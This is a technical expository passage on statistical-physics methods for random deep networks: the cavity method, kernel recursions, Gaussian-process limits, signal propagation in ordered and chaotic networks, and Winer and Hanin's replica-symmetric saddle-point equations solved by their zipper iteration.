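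If the old spins are only weakly correlated, $g$ is a sum of many nearly independent terms and is approximately Gaussian. Its mean is $\bar g = \sum_i J_{0i}m_i$ and its variance is $\frac1N\sum_i(1-m_i^2) = 1-q$. Adding the new spin multiplies the Gibbs weight by $e^{\beta s_0 g}$. Averaging this factor over $g$ gives $e^{\beta s_0\bar g + \beta^2(1-q)/2}$. The second term in the exponent is the same for $s_0 = +1$ and $s_0 = -1$, so the mean of the new spin is $\tanh(\beta\bar g)$.

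From one draw of the new couplings to another, $\bar g$ is Gaussian with variance $q$. Since the new spin is no different from the old ones, the average of its squared mean must also equal $q$:

$$q = \mathbb{E}\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\, z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The replica calculation gives the same equation if all pairs of distinct replicas have the same overlap $q$. For $\beta$ up to 1, the only solution is $q = 0$, because $\tanh^2 t$ is less than $t^2$ for nonzero $t$, which makes the right-hand side smaller than $\beta^2 q$ for any positive $q$. A positive solution appears above $\beta = 1$, the same threshold at which the attraction between two replicas begins to outweigh the shortage of similar configurations.

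Mézard also used the cavity method to rederive Gardner's storage capacity in 1989. The method assumes that the spins are only weakly correlated, and this physical assumption replaces the question of how to continue in $n$. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model the assumption fails below the critical temperature, where the Gibbs distribution splits among several regions. The spins are then correlated because knowing which region the system is in gives information about many of them at once. The argument can still be applied within each region, but one must also work out how adding a spin changes the relative weights of the regions.

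## The overlap between two fixed inputs

The linear network has no hidden layers, so its average over the weights depends on the inputs only through their overlaps. A deep network changes these overlaps at every layer. If one chooses the inputs before drawing the weights, the overlaps in one layer of a wide network determine those in the next.

Take a few fixed inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and pass them all through the same random perceptron. Write $Q^{(0)}_{ab} = x_a\cdot x_b/N^{(0)}$ for the overlap between two inputs, and

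$$Q^{(\ell)}_{ab} = \frac{1}{N^{(\ell)}}\sum_{j} \sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x_a)\big)\,\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x_b)\big)$$

for the overlap between their activations in hidden layer $\ell$.

### Averaging over one layer of weights

Hold the activations in layer $\ell$ fixed and draw the next layer's weights, which are independent of them. Each preactivation $z^{(\ell+1)}_i(x_a) = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\sigma(z^{(\ell)}_j(x_a))$ is then a fixed linear combination of Gaussian weights. All the preactivations, for all neurons and all inputs, are therefore jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Since the weights are independent with variance $1/N^{(\ell)}$, the covariance is

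$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^{(\ell+1)}_i(x_a)\, z^{(\ell+1)}_k(x_b)\big] = \delta_{ik}\,\frac{1}{N^{(\ell)}}\sum_j \sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x_a)\big)\,\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j(x_b)\big) = \delta_{ik}\, Q^{(\ell)}_{ab}.$$

A mean-zero Gaussian distribution depends only on its covariance, which here depends on the activations only through $Q^{(\ell)}$, so the overlaps are enough to determine the distribution. This holds exactly at any width, and Winer and Hanin call it the key insight behind their replica calculation. Different neurons have separate weights, so their responses are independent given $Q^{(\ell)}$.

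The overlap $Q^{(\ell+1)}_{ab}$ is therefore an average of $N^{(\ell+1)}$ independent terms with the same distribution. By the law of large numbers it converges to the mean of one term as the width grows:

$$Q^{(\ell+1)}_{ab} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u_a)\,\sigma(u_b)\big], \qquad (u_a, u_b) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \begin{pmatrix} Q^{(\ell)}_{aa} & Q^{(\ell)}_{ab}\\ Q^{(\ell)}_{ab} & Q^{(\ell)}_{bb}\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

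At width $N$ the deviations are of order $1/\sqrt N$. The right-hand side varies smoothly with $Q^{(\ell)}$ for the usual activation functions, so at any fixed depth the accumulated deviations also vanish as the widths grow.

This kernel recursion uses only the two squared lengths and the overlap for each pair of inputs, and adding a third input does not change these values for the first two. If the weights have variance $v_w/N$ and each neuron also has a random bias of variance $v_b$, the covariance of the preactivations becomes $v_b + v_w Q^{(\ell)}_{ab}$, and the rest of the argument is the same.

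### The Gaussian-process limit

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The output of a random network of finite width is Gaussian for a given $Q^{(L)}$, but $Q^{(L)}$ varies between draws of the weights, so the overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances and the output is not exactly a Gaussian process. As the hidden layers widen, $Q^{(L)}$ converges to the value given by the recursion, and the output, divided by the square root of the width, becomes a Gaussian process with covariance $Q^{(L)}_{ab}$.

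Radford Neal proved this in 1994 for one hidden layer, where the output is a sum of independent contributions from the hidden neurons and the central limit theorem applies directly. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended the result to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer received exactly Gaussian preactivations from the layer before. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews and colleagues let all the widths grow together. The proof is harder in this case because the neurons in a finite layer all depend on the same random overlaps in the layer before, so they are not independent. Conditioning on those overlaps, as above, removes the dependence.

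In the limit, Bayesian prediction requires only linear algebra. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new input and the training inputs, $t$ the training targets and $\epsilon^2$ the variance of their noise. The mean prediction for the new input is $k_*^{T}(K + \epsilon^2 I)^{-1}t$. Lee and colleagues computed it for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, treating the class labels as numbers to predict. The best such predictor often beat networks of the same type trained by gradient descent, and wider trained networks came closer to it. Matthews and colleagues compared the process with finite Bayesian networks, whose weights they sampled. This tests the limit more directly, because gradient descent does not in general sample from the Bayesian distribution.

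### Orthogonal inputs in a ReLU network

For two inputs of the same length, we track the cosine of the angle between their activations, $c = Q_{ab}/\sqrt{Q_{aa}Q_{bb}}$. ReLU sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves the mean square. Weights of variance $2/N$ compensate for this, so the preactivations have the same variance in every layer. With variance $1/N$, the activations would shrink from layer to layer, but the cosines would be the same, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant.

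One can do the Gaussian integral for ReLU exactly. A layer changes the cosine from $c$ to

$$\kappa(c) = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)\Big],$$

which machine-learning researchers know as the arccosine kernel, after work by Cho and Saul in 2009.

If the two inputs are orthogonal, their first-layer preactivations are independent standard Gaussians, up to a common scale. The expected product of the activations is then the square of the mean of ReLU, $(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2 = 1/(2\pi)$. Dividing by the mean square, $1/2$, gives a cosine of $1/\pi \approx 0.318$, which is positive because ReLU activations are never negative. Applying $\kappa$ repeatedly gives 0.494 after the second hidden layer, 0.605 after the third, and 0.872 after the tenth. These values hold at infinite width. With 1,000 neurons in the first hidden layer, the cosine there has a standard deviation of about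 0.02 from one network to another.

### Networks that merge inputs and networks that separate them

In the ReLU network all pairs of inputs eventually become parallel, but other activation functions can keep inputs apart. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, distinguished the two cases by the slope of the map at $c = 1$. They considered networks with biases, in which the variance of the preactivations typically converges to some fixed value $q$ after a few layers. From then on the correlation between a neuron's preactivations for the two inputs follows

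$$\kappa(c) = \frac{v_b + v_w\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u_a)\sigma(u_b)]}{q},$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ have variance $q$ and correlation $c$. Identical inputs stay identical, so $\kappa(1) = 1$. Differentiating a Gaussian average with respect to a covariance puts a derivative on each of the two factors, which gives the slope

$$\chi = \kappa'(1) = v_w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(\sqrt q\, z)^2\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

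The squared distance between two preactivation vectors of equal length is proportional to $1-c$, so each layer multiplies a small squared distance by $\chi$. If $\chi$ is below 1, nearby inputs merge, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. If $\chi$ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart and the network is chaotic.

In a chaotic network, the correlation between two inputs converges to a second fixed point $c^* < 1$, so nearly parallel inputs separate while inputs with a correlation below $c^*$ move closer together. For a tanh network with biases, $c^*$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the weights grow, because the weights and the nonlinearity decorrelate the inputs, while the biases, which are the same for every input, correlate them. Simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer agreed with these predictions. The lengths converged in about 4 layers and the correlations in about 20.

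*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) uses the slope $\chi$ to define a depth scale $\xi$. In an ordered network, $1-c$ eventually shrinks with depth $\ell$ like $\chi^\ell = e^{-\ell/\xi}$, where $\xi = -1/\log\chi$. It falls by a factor of $e$ about every 9.5 layers when $\chi = 0.9$, and about every 100 layers when $\chi = 0.99$. In a chaotic network, $\xi$ is computed from the slope at $c^*$ instead. At the boundary between the two phases, where $\chi = 1$, $\xi$ is infinite.

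Schoenholz and colleagues expected a network to be trainable only if some difference between its inputs survives to the last layer. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with weight variances $v_w$ between 1 and 4, and found that training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$. They did not explain the factor of 6. The mean square of the gradients used in training changes by a factor of about the slope $\chi$ with each layer going back from the output, so gradients vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones. The derivation falsely assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, but its predictions agreed well with measurements in 240-layer networks. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, removes the boundary between ordered and chaotic networks because two copies of the same input no longer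 stay identical. Switching off only 1 per cent of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares the boundary to an absorbing phase transition, in which a system can enter a state but never leave it. Here that state is $c = 1$. According to the forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the work of Poole, Schoenholz and their co-authors also led to Greg Yang's Tensor Programs, a general theory of wide networks. Yang used the theory to derive a rule for transferring training settings from narrow networks to wide ones.

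Variance-preserving ReLU networks lie exactly on the boundary. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for half of all preactivations and 0 for the rest, so $\chi = 2\cdot\frac12 = 1$. Inputs still merge, because $\kappa(c)$ exceeds $c$ everywhere below 1, but they do so slowly. Expanding the formula near $c = 1$ gives

$$1-\kappa(c) \approx (1-c) - \frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}(1-c)^{3/2},$$

and therefore $1 - c$ eventually falls like $44/\ell^2$ instead of exponentially. Schoenholz and colleagues excluded ReLU from their theory because the lengths need not converge. With variance-preserving weights and no biases the lengths never change, so the map still applies.

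### When outputs are nearly independent

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a deep random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as a random function would. They considered networks without biases and chose the weight variance so that every preactivation has variance 1. They proved that, for two inputs that are not multiples of each other, the correlation between the outputs decays exponentially with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero under a standard Gaussian, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)] = 0$. Tanh satisfies this condition, but ReLU does not.

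The proof expands $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, $\sigma(z) = \sum_m a_m\mathrm{He}_m(z)$. These polynomials are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, and for two standard Gaussians with correlation $c$ the average of $\mathrm{He}_m(u_a)\mathrm{He}_m(u_b)$ is $m!\,c^m$. The map therefore becomes a power series,

$$\kappa(c) = \sum_{m\ge0} p_m c^m, \qquad p_m = \frac{m!\,a_m^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

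whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. Its slope at 1 is $\chi = \sum_m m\,p_m$, the average degree of the polynomials in the expansion.

Such a curve is convex between 0 and 1 and ends at the point $(1,1)$. If its slope there is at most 1, it lies above the diagonal $\kappa(c) = c$ for $0 \le c < 1$, and repeated application makes every correlation converge to 1. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve meets the diagonal at exactly one lower point $c^*$, and every starting value strictly between $-1$ and 1 converges to it. Purely linear activation functions are the exception, because they have $\kappa(c) = c$ and leave every correlation unchanged. The limit is 0 only if $\kappa(0) = p_0 = 0$. Since $a_0$ is the Gaussian mean of $\sigma$, this is the condition in the theorem.

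For ReLU, $p_0 = 1/\pi$, which is the cosine between two orthogonal inputs after one layer. Subtracting the constant $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ from ReLU removes this term and raises the slope of the map from input cosine to output cosine, evaluated at 1, from 1 to about 1.47.

| Hidden layers | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.426 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.356 |
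| 3 | 0.738 | 0.291 |

The exponential decay applies to the infinite-width covariance. A network of width $N$ also has corrections of order $1/N$, which do not decay with depth in the same way. For most activation functions, Dunbar and Aaronson need a width that grows exponentially with depth to keep these corrections smaller than the correlations. They analyze the corrections using an expansion by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, and assume that its higher terms stay small.

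Dunbar and Aaronson wanted random-looking networks for a conjecture of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has a property that random circuits almost never have, there is a short explanation that a fast algorithm can check, and that the algorithm wrongly accepts an explanation for at most 1 per cent of random circuits. If the conjecture is true, rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure in the circuit. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, where the property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made of plus and minus ones gives all-negative outputs. As they state it, this property does not seem rare. Each input gives all-negative outputs with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of such inputs is 1, and if the outputs were independent, about 37 per cent of networks would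 have none. In the original version, for reversible circuits, the corresponding expected number is $2^n$.

### Two copies of a recurrent network

In a recurrent network the neurons feed back on one another through the same couplings at every moment, so one cannot average over a fresh set of weights at each step. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, nevertheless obtained a similar equation for two inputs. The current $h_i$ into neuron $i$ obeys

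$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(h_j) + f_i ,$$

where the couplings $J_{ij}$ have variance $g^2/N$, $\phi$ is an S-shaped function and $f_i$ is a constant external input of variance $s^2$. The two replicas have the same couplings but receive different inputs, whose correlation is $\rho$. The inputs stand for two behavioural contexts, such as two tasks that an animal performs.

For large $N$ the currents are approximately Gaussian. Let $C_{12}$ be the overlap between the time-averaged activities of the two replicas. The currents into a given neuron in the two replicas have covariance $g^2C_{12} + \rho s^2$, and this covariance determines $C_{12}$. The overlap is therefore a fixed point of an equation like the layer recursion, with the external inputs in place of the biases.

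Zhao and colleagues solved the equations for $g = 3$, where the activity fluctuates chaotically until the input strength $s$ reaches about 4.15. The cosine between the time-averaged activities stays close to $\rho$, falling slightly as the inputs grow stronger and then levelling off. The fluctuations around these averages occur in much the same directions in both replicas when the inputs are weak, but with strong inputs the directions can differ substantially even when $\rho$ is about 0.95.

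The comparison with neural recordings concerns dimensionality, the effective number of independent directions in which the activity varies. For the time-averaged responses to $N_c$ unrelated inputs, their formula amounts to

$$\frac1D = \frac1{N_c} + \overline{\cos^2},$$

where $D$ is the dimensionality and the last term is the mean squared cosine between the responses to two such inputs. Recordings from prefrontal cortex came close to this prediction. However, the experimenters had measured dimensionality in another way, by counting the components needed to explain 80 per cent of the variance, and Zhao and colleagues had to assume that each block of the task contained two contexts.

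A second comparison used the fluctuations within one context, in recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions. For recordings longer than the time over which the activity stays correlated, the model gave dimensionalities as low as the measured ones. The model did not fit shorter recordings. The agreement is weak evidence for random wiring, since the possible predictions span only about three dimensions and differ little from those for neurons that do not interact. Zhao and colleagues conclude that low dimensionality cannot distinguish random from structured circuits. The predicted cosine between responses would test the model's assumptions about single neurons, but in natural behaviour the inputs to a brain area are usually hidden. They suggest controlling the inputs by stimulating neurons with light.

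### Why the number of replicas need not go to zero

The calculations for fixed inputs to a perceptron did not use the limit $n \to 0$, because the number of inputs is a positive integer and the quantity to average over the weights is a product of activations, with no logarithm. The limit becomes necessary when the inputs depend on the weights. For example, the mean overlap between two inputs drawn from a Gibbs distribution contains the factor $1/Z^2$, and $Z$ is different for each draw of the weights. The replica method replaces $1/Z^2$ with $Z^{n-2}$, which for integer $n > 2$ adds $n-2$ further inputs to the calculation, and then lets $n$ go to 0. At $\beta = 0$ every network has $Z = 1$, so $Z^{n-2} = 1$ for every $n$.

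Winer and Hanin's equations for the matrices $Q^{(\ell)}$ and $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ of a deep network show the same thing. Let $w(\Sigma; Q)$ be the average of $e^{\frac12\sum_{ab}\Sigma_{ab}\sigma(u_a)\sigma(u_b)}$ over Gaussian variables $u_a$ with covariance $Q$. The saddle-point equations are

$$Q^{(0)} = (I-\Sigma^{(0)})^{-1}, \qquad Q^{(\ell)}_{ab} = \big\langle\sigma(u_a)\sigma(u_b)\big\rangle_{\Sigma^{(\ell)};\,Q^{(\ell-1)}},$$

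$$\Sigma^{(L)}_{ab} = \beta^2, \qquad \Sigma^{(\ell)} \propto \frac{\partial}{\partial Q^{(\ell)}}\log w\big(\Sigma^{(\ell+1)};Q^{(\ell)}\big) \quad (\ell < L),$$

where the angle brackets are an average with the weight that appears in $w$.

At $\beta = 0$ the last dual matrix $\Sigma^{(L)}$ is zero, so $w(0;Q) = 1$ for every $Q$. Its derivative therefore vanishes, and $\Sigma^{(L-1)}$ is zero too. Repeating this step down to the input shows that every dual matrix is zero. The average in the second equation then becomes an ordinary Gaussian average with covariance $Q^{(\ell-1)}$, so the equation reduces to the kernel recursion for any number of replicas. The first equation gives $Q^{(0)} = I$, because inputs drawn from the Gaussian prior are almost orthogonal in high dimensions. For ReLU the cosines between replicas are therefore again 0, 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605. When $\beta$ is positive,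 the dual matrices are nonzero, and the overlaps in each layer depend on later layers as well as earlier ones.

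## The replica calculation for a deep network with frozen weights

Winer and Hanin freeze the network's weights and sample inputs from the Gibbs distribution with the output $H(x)$ as energy, which favors inputs with unusually negative outputs. They use replicas to find how similar these inputs are to one another and how similar their activations are in each hidden layer.

For integer $n$, the average to compute is

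$$\mathbb{E}Z^n = \int \prod_{a=1}^n \frac{d^{N^{(0)}}x_a\; e^{-|x_a|^2/2}}{(2\pi)^{N^{(0)}/2}}\;\; \mathbb{E}\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_a H(x_a)\Big).$$

As before, $Q^{(0)}$ contains the overlaps between the inputs, and $Q^{(\ell)}$ those between their activations in hidden layer $\ell$.

### The replicated action

It is easiest to start at the output. If we hold the last hidden layer's activations fixed and average over the readout weights, the $n$ outputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $N^{(L)}Q^{(L)}_{ab}$. Therefore

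$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\beta\sum_a H(x_a)}\,\Big|\,Q^{(L)}\Big] = \exp\Big(\frac{\beta^2}{2}N^{(L)}\sum_{a,b}Q^{(L)}_{ab}\Big).$$

This factor is large when the activations are large and when different replicas have similar ones.

We also need the probability of each $Q^{(L)}$, which we can find one layer at a time. Given $Q^{(\ell-1)}$, the preactivations $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of a neuron in the $n$ replicas are Gaussian with covariance $Q^{(\ell-1)}$, independently for each neuron. Introducing a dual matrix $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ to fix the overlaps of their activations gives

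$$P\big(Q^{(\ell)}\,\big|\,Q^{(\ell-1)}\big) = \int d\Sigma^{(\ell)}\exp\Big\{N^{(\ell)}\Big[\log w\big(\Sigma^{(\ell)};Q^{(\ell-1)}\big)-\frac12\sum_{a,b}\Sigma^{(\ell)}_{ab}Q^{(\ell)}_{ab}\Big]\Big\}.$$

As before, $w(\Sigma;Q)$ is the average of $e^{\frac12\sum_{ab}\Sigma_{ab}\sigma(u_a)\sigma(u_b)}$ over Gaussian variables with covariance $Q$. Winer and Hanin write it as $\mathcal{Z}_{\Sigma;Q}$, since it acts as a partition function for the $n$ copies of a single neuron.

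At the input, the prior makes the replicas nearly orthogonal. The probability density of another overlap matrix is approximately $e^{-N^{(0)}\mathrm{KL}(Q^{(0)}|I)}$, where

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,|\,I) = \frac12\big(\operatorname{tr}Q - \log\det Q - n\big)$$

is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the two distributions are Gaussians with covariances $Q$ and $I$. For two inputs of squared length $N^{(0)}$ and overlap $q$ it equals $-\frac12\log(1-q^2)$. In 100 dimensions, an overlap of 0.3 is therefore less likely than an overlap of 0 by a factor of about 110.

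Multiplying all these factors gives $\mathbb{E}Z^n = \int dQ\,d\Sigma\; e^{S}$, with the action

$$S = \frac{\beta^2}{2}N^{(L)}\sum_{a,b}Q^{(L)}_{ab} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}N^{(\ell)}\Big[\log w\big(\Sigma^{(\ell)};Q^{(\ell-1)}\big)-\frac12\sum_{a,b}\Sigma^{(\ell)}_{ab}Q^{(\ell)}_{ab}\Big] - N^{(0)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q^{(0)}|I\big).$$

For integer $n$, one can read the action as a reward from the readout term minus a penalty from each layer. The readout term is larger when the activations in the last layer are large and similar. The bracket for layer $\ell$, evaluated at its saddle point in $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, is zero if $Q^{(\ell)}$ has the value that the kernel recursion predicts from $Q^{(\ell-1)}$, and negative otherwise. For inputs chosen in advance, the probability of a deviation from the recursion is exponentially small in the width. But the volume of possible inputs is exponentially large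 in their dimension, so a typical network can still have some inputs that produce such a deviation.

### Saddle-point equations

Setting the derivatives of $S$ to zero gives the following equations, where $\langle\cdot\rangle_{\Sigma;Q}$ is again an average with the weight that appears in $w(\Sigma;Q)$:

$$Q^{(0)} = \big(I-\Sigma^{(0)}\big)^{-1}, \qquad Q^{(\ell)}_{ab} = \big\langle\sigma(u_a)\sigma(u_b)\big\rangle_{\Sigma^{(\ell)};\,Q^{(\ell-1)}} \quad (1\le\ell\le L),$$

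$$\Sigma^{(L)}_{ab}=\beta^2, \qquad \Sigma^{(\ell)} = \frac{N^{(\ell+1)}}{N^{(\ell)}}\,\big(Q^{(\ell)}\big)^{-1}\Big[\big\langle uu^{T}\big\rangle_{\Sigma^{(\ell+1)};\,Q^{(\ell)}} - Q^{(\ell)}\Big]\big(Q^{(\ell)}\big)^{-1} \quad (0\le\ell<L).$$

(The April 2025 preprint has the prefactor $N^{(\ell-1)}/2N^{(\ell)}$ in the last equation. Differentiating its own action gives the prefactor above.)

The first line passes overlaps forward, as the kernel recursion does. A nonzero $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ gives more weight in the average to preactivations that help produce a negative output.

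The second line passes the duals backward, starting from $\Sigma^{(L)}_{ab}=\beta^2$ at the readout. The bracket compares the covariance of the preactivations with and without the influence of later layers. The difference, suitably scaled, is the dual matrix for the layer before. When the duals are small, the equation for two distinct replicas simplifies to

$$\Sigma^{(\ell)}_{ab}\approx\frac{N^{(\ell+1)}}{N^{(\ell)}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(u_a)\sigma'(u_b)\big]\;\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}_{ab}.$$

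The average on the right is the slope of the kernel with respect to the overlap. If the two replicas had identical preactivations, this slope would be $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)^2]$, the factor by which squared gradients change from layer to layer. In an ordered network with equal widths, the readout's influence therefore weakens toward the input.

Other ways of selecting inputs change only the starting point of the backward pass. For example, to favour inputs with a long activation vector in the last hidden layer, Winer and Hanin replace the readout term with $\beta N^{(L)}\sum_a Q^{(L)}_{aa}$. The last dual matrix is then $2\beta\,\delta_{ab}$, which does not couple different replicas directly. The replicas become coupled in the earlier layers because they share weights.

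### The replica-symmetric solution as $n\to0$

To let $n$ go to 0, we need a form for the matrices that makes sense when $n$ is not an integer. The simplest is the replica-symmetric form,

$$Q^{(\ell)}_{ab} = c^{(\ell)}\delta_{ab}+q^{(\ell)}, \qquad \Sigma^{(\ell)}_{ab} = \Lambda^{(\ell)}\delta_{ab}+\Gamma^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $q^{(\ell)}$ is the overlap between two different replicas and $c^{(\ell)}+q^{(\ell)}$ is the squared length of each, divided by the dimension. The calculation now involves four numbers per layer instead of two $n\times n$ matrices.

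The preactivation of a neuron in replica $a$ splits into a part $z$ of variance $q^{(\ell-1)}$, which is the same for all replicas, and a separate part of variance $c^{(\ell-1)}$ for each replica. The part of the dual matrix that couples replicas can be removed with the identity $e^{\frac12\Gamma(\sum_a\sigma_a)^2}=\mathbb{E}_g\,e^{g\sum_a\sigma_a}$, where $g$ is Gaussian with variance $\Gamma$. For given $z$ and $g$ the replicas are independent, so $w = \mathbb{E}_{z,g}\,\phi_\ell(z,g)^n$, with

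$$\phi_\ell(z,g) = \mathbb{E}_t\exp\Big(g\,\sigma(u)+\tfrac12\Lambda^{(\ell)}\sigma(u)^2\Big),\qquad u = z+\sqrt{c^{(\ell-1)}}\;t,\quad t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

As $n$ goes to 0, $\frac1n\log w$ becomes $\mathbb{E}_{z,g}\log\phi_\ell$. Winer and Hanin introduced another Gaussian variable, with variance $\Lambda$, for the $\Lambda$ term. For sine activations they found solutions that required a negative variance, and they replaced the Gaussian with a "pseudodistribution". Doing the integral over the extra variable analytically gives the formula above, which allows either sign of $\Lambda$.

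In the last hidden layer, $\Lambda^{(L)}=0$ and $\Gamma^{(L)}=\beta^2$, so $g$ has the same distribution as $-\beta$ times a readout weight. Therefore $\phi_L$ is the partition function of one neuron. The frozen weights fix the neuron's readout weight and the shared part $z$ of its preactivation, while the rest of its preactivation varies with the sampled input.

Let $\langle\cdot\rangle$ be the average over $t$ with the weight that appears in $\phi_\ell$. The forward equations become

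$$q^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}_{z,g}\,\langle\sigma(u)\rangle^2,\qquad c^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}_{z,g}\big[\langle\sigma(u)^2\rangle-\langle\sigma(u)\rangle^2\big].$$

Thus $q^{(\ell)}$ is the mean square of a neuron's average activation, and $c^{(\ell)}$ is the variance of its activation across sampled inputs. The first equation has the same form as the cavity equation for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, $q=\mathbb{E}\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z)$, where $\tanh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)$ is the average state of a spin.

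The backward equations are

$$\Gamma^{(\ell)} = \frac{N^{(\ell+1)}}{N^{(\ell)}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,g}\Big(\frac{\partial\log\phi_{\ell+1}}{\partial z}\Big)^2,\qquad \Lambda^{(\ell)} = \frac{N^{(\ell+1)}}{N^{(\ell)}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,g}\,\frac{\partial^2\log\phi_{\ell+1}}{\partial z^2}.$$

The first derivative measures how much a small increase in the preactivation would help make the output negative. A neuron in layer $\ell$ receives this signal from each of the $N^{(\ell+1)}$ neurons above it, through weights of variance $1/N^{(\ell)}$, which is why the ratio of widths appears. At the input, $c^{(0)} = 1/(1-\Lambda^{(0)})$ and $q^{(0)}=\Gamma^{(0)}/(1-\Lambda^{(0)})^2$.

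The mean output follows from the solution because, at a stationary point, changing $\beta$ affects $S$ only through the readout term, where $\beta$ appears explicitly. In the limit $n\to0$, the sum $\frac1n\sum_{ab}Q^{(L)}_{ab}$ is $c^{(L)}$, so the mean output is $-\beta N^{(L)}c^{(L)}$.

### The zipper iteration

The forward equations need the duals and the backward equations need the overlaps, so one has to solve them together. Winer and Hanin do so by alternating between them, which they call the zipper method:

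1. Choose starting values for $c$, $q$, $\Lambda$ and $\Gamma$ in every layer. Zero works for small and intermediate $\beta$. For larger $\beta$, they suggest starting from the solution at a smaller $\beta$.
2. Go from the input to the last hidden layer, updating $c^{(\ell)}$ and $q^{(\ell)}$ with the current duals.
3. Set $\Lambda^{(L)}=0$ and $\Gamma^{(L)}=\beta^2$. Go back to the input, updating $\Lambda^{(\ell)}$ and $\Gamma^{(\ell)}$ with the new overlaps.
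4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, usually after no more than four or five rounds.

If the duals start at zero, the first forward pass is the kernel recursion. For a linear network with one hidden layer as wide as the input, this pass gives $q=0$ in both layers. The backward pass then gives $\Gamma^{(0)}=\beta^2$, and the second forward pass gives $q^{(0)}=\beta^2$ and $q^{(1)}=2\beta^2$, which is already the exact solution. Winer and Hanin state that the method is guaranteed to work at small $\beta$ and report that it also seems to converge at large $\beta$.

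The iteration cannot break replica symmetry by itself. Relabeling the replicas leaves a replica-symmetric matrix unchanged, and the equations treat all replicas alike. Each update therefore produces another replica-symmetric matrix, even if the correct solution breaks the symmetry. For this reason, Winer and Hanin start with overlaps that differ very slightly between pairs of replicas and check whether the differences grow or shrink.

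A shrinking difference shows only that the symmetric solution is stable against small changes. A very different solution could still be the correct one. Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine and Fyodorov (2024), in *Superposition of plane waves in high spatial dimensions*, discuss such a case in a landscape closely related to a network with one hidden layer. There the system can jump from a replica-symmetric phase to one with broken symmetry. Stability analysis cannot locate the jump, so one has to compare the energies of the two solutions. A slightly perturbed zipper iteration could miss a transition of this kind in a network.

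### Why the output is not a Gaussian random function

For inputs chosen in advance, the output of a wide network is a Gaussian process with a known kernel. When the hidden layers and the input have comparable widths, however, we generally get wrong answers for extreme inputs if we simplify the calculation by treating $H$ as a Gaussian random function with that covariance from the start and applying the general formula for Gaussian energies.

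The output is a sum over hidden neurons, which the central limit theorem describes when the sum has its typical size, here of order $\sqrt N$. The Gibbs distribution selects outputs of order $N$, which require the average contribution of each neuron to change by an amount of order 1. How easily it can change depends on the whole distribution of a neuron's activation, but the kernel gives only averages of products of two activations. Winer and Hanin compare their generalisation of the kernel recursion to the step from the central limit theorem to extreme value theory.

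We can see the change in a single ReLU neuron in the last hidden layer. We set $\beta=1$, $z=0$ and $c^{(L-1)}=1$, so that without selection the preactivation is a standard Gaussian and the mean activation is 0.40. The Gibbs distribution multiplies the probability of each preactivation $u$ by $e^{-W\sigma(u)}$, where $W$ is the readout weight.

| | $W=-1$ | $W=+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the neuron is active | 0.74 | 0.34 |
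| Mean activation | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Mean activation in the Gaussian approximation | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Before selection, the contributions of two such neurons to the output cancel on average. After selection, they add up to about $-0.77$, and a similar shift in all the neurons makes the total output proportional to the width. The Gaussian approximation keeps only the mean and variance of the activation before selection, and gives $-0.68$. When $\beta W$ is above about 1.2, it also gives negative mean activations, which are impossible for ReLU. In deeper networks, the backward pass shifts the earlier layers in a similar way.

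### The Gaussian-landscape limit

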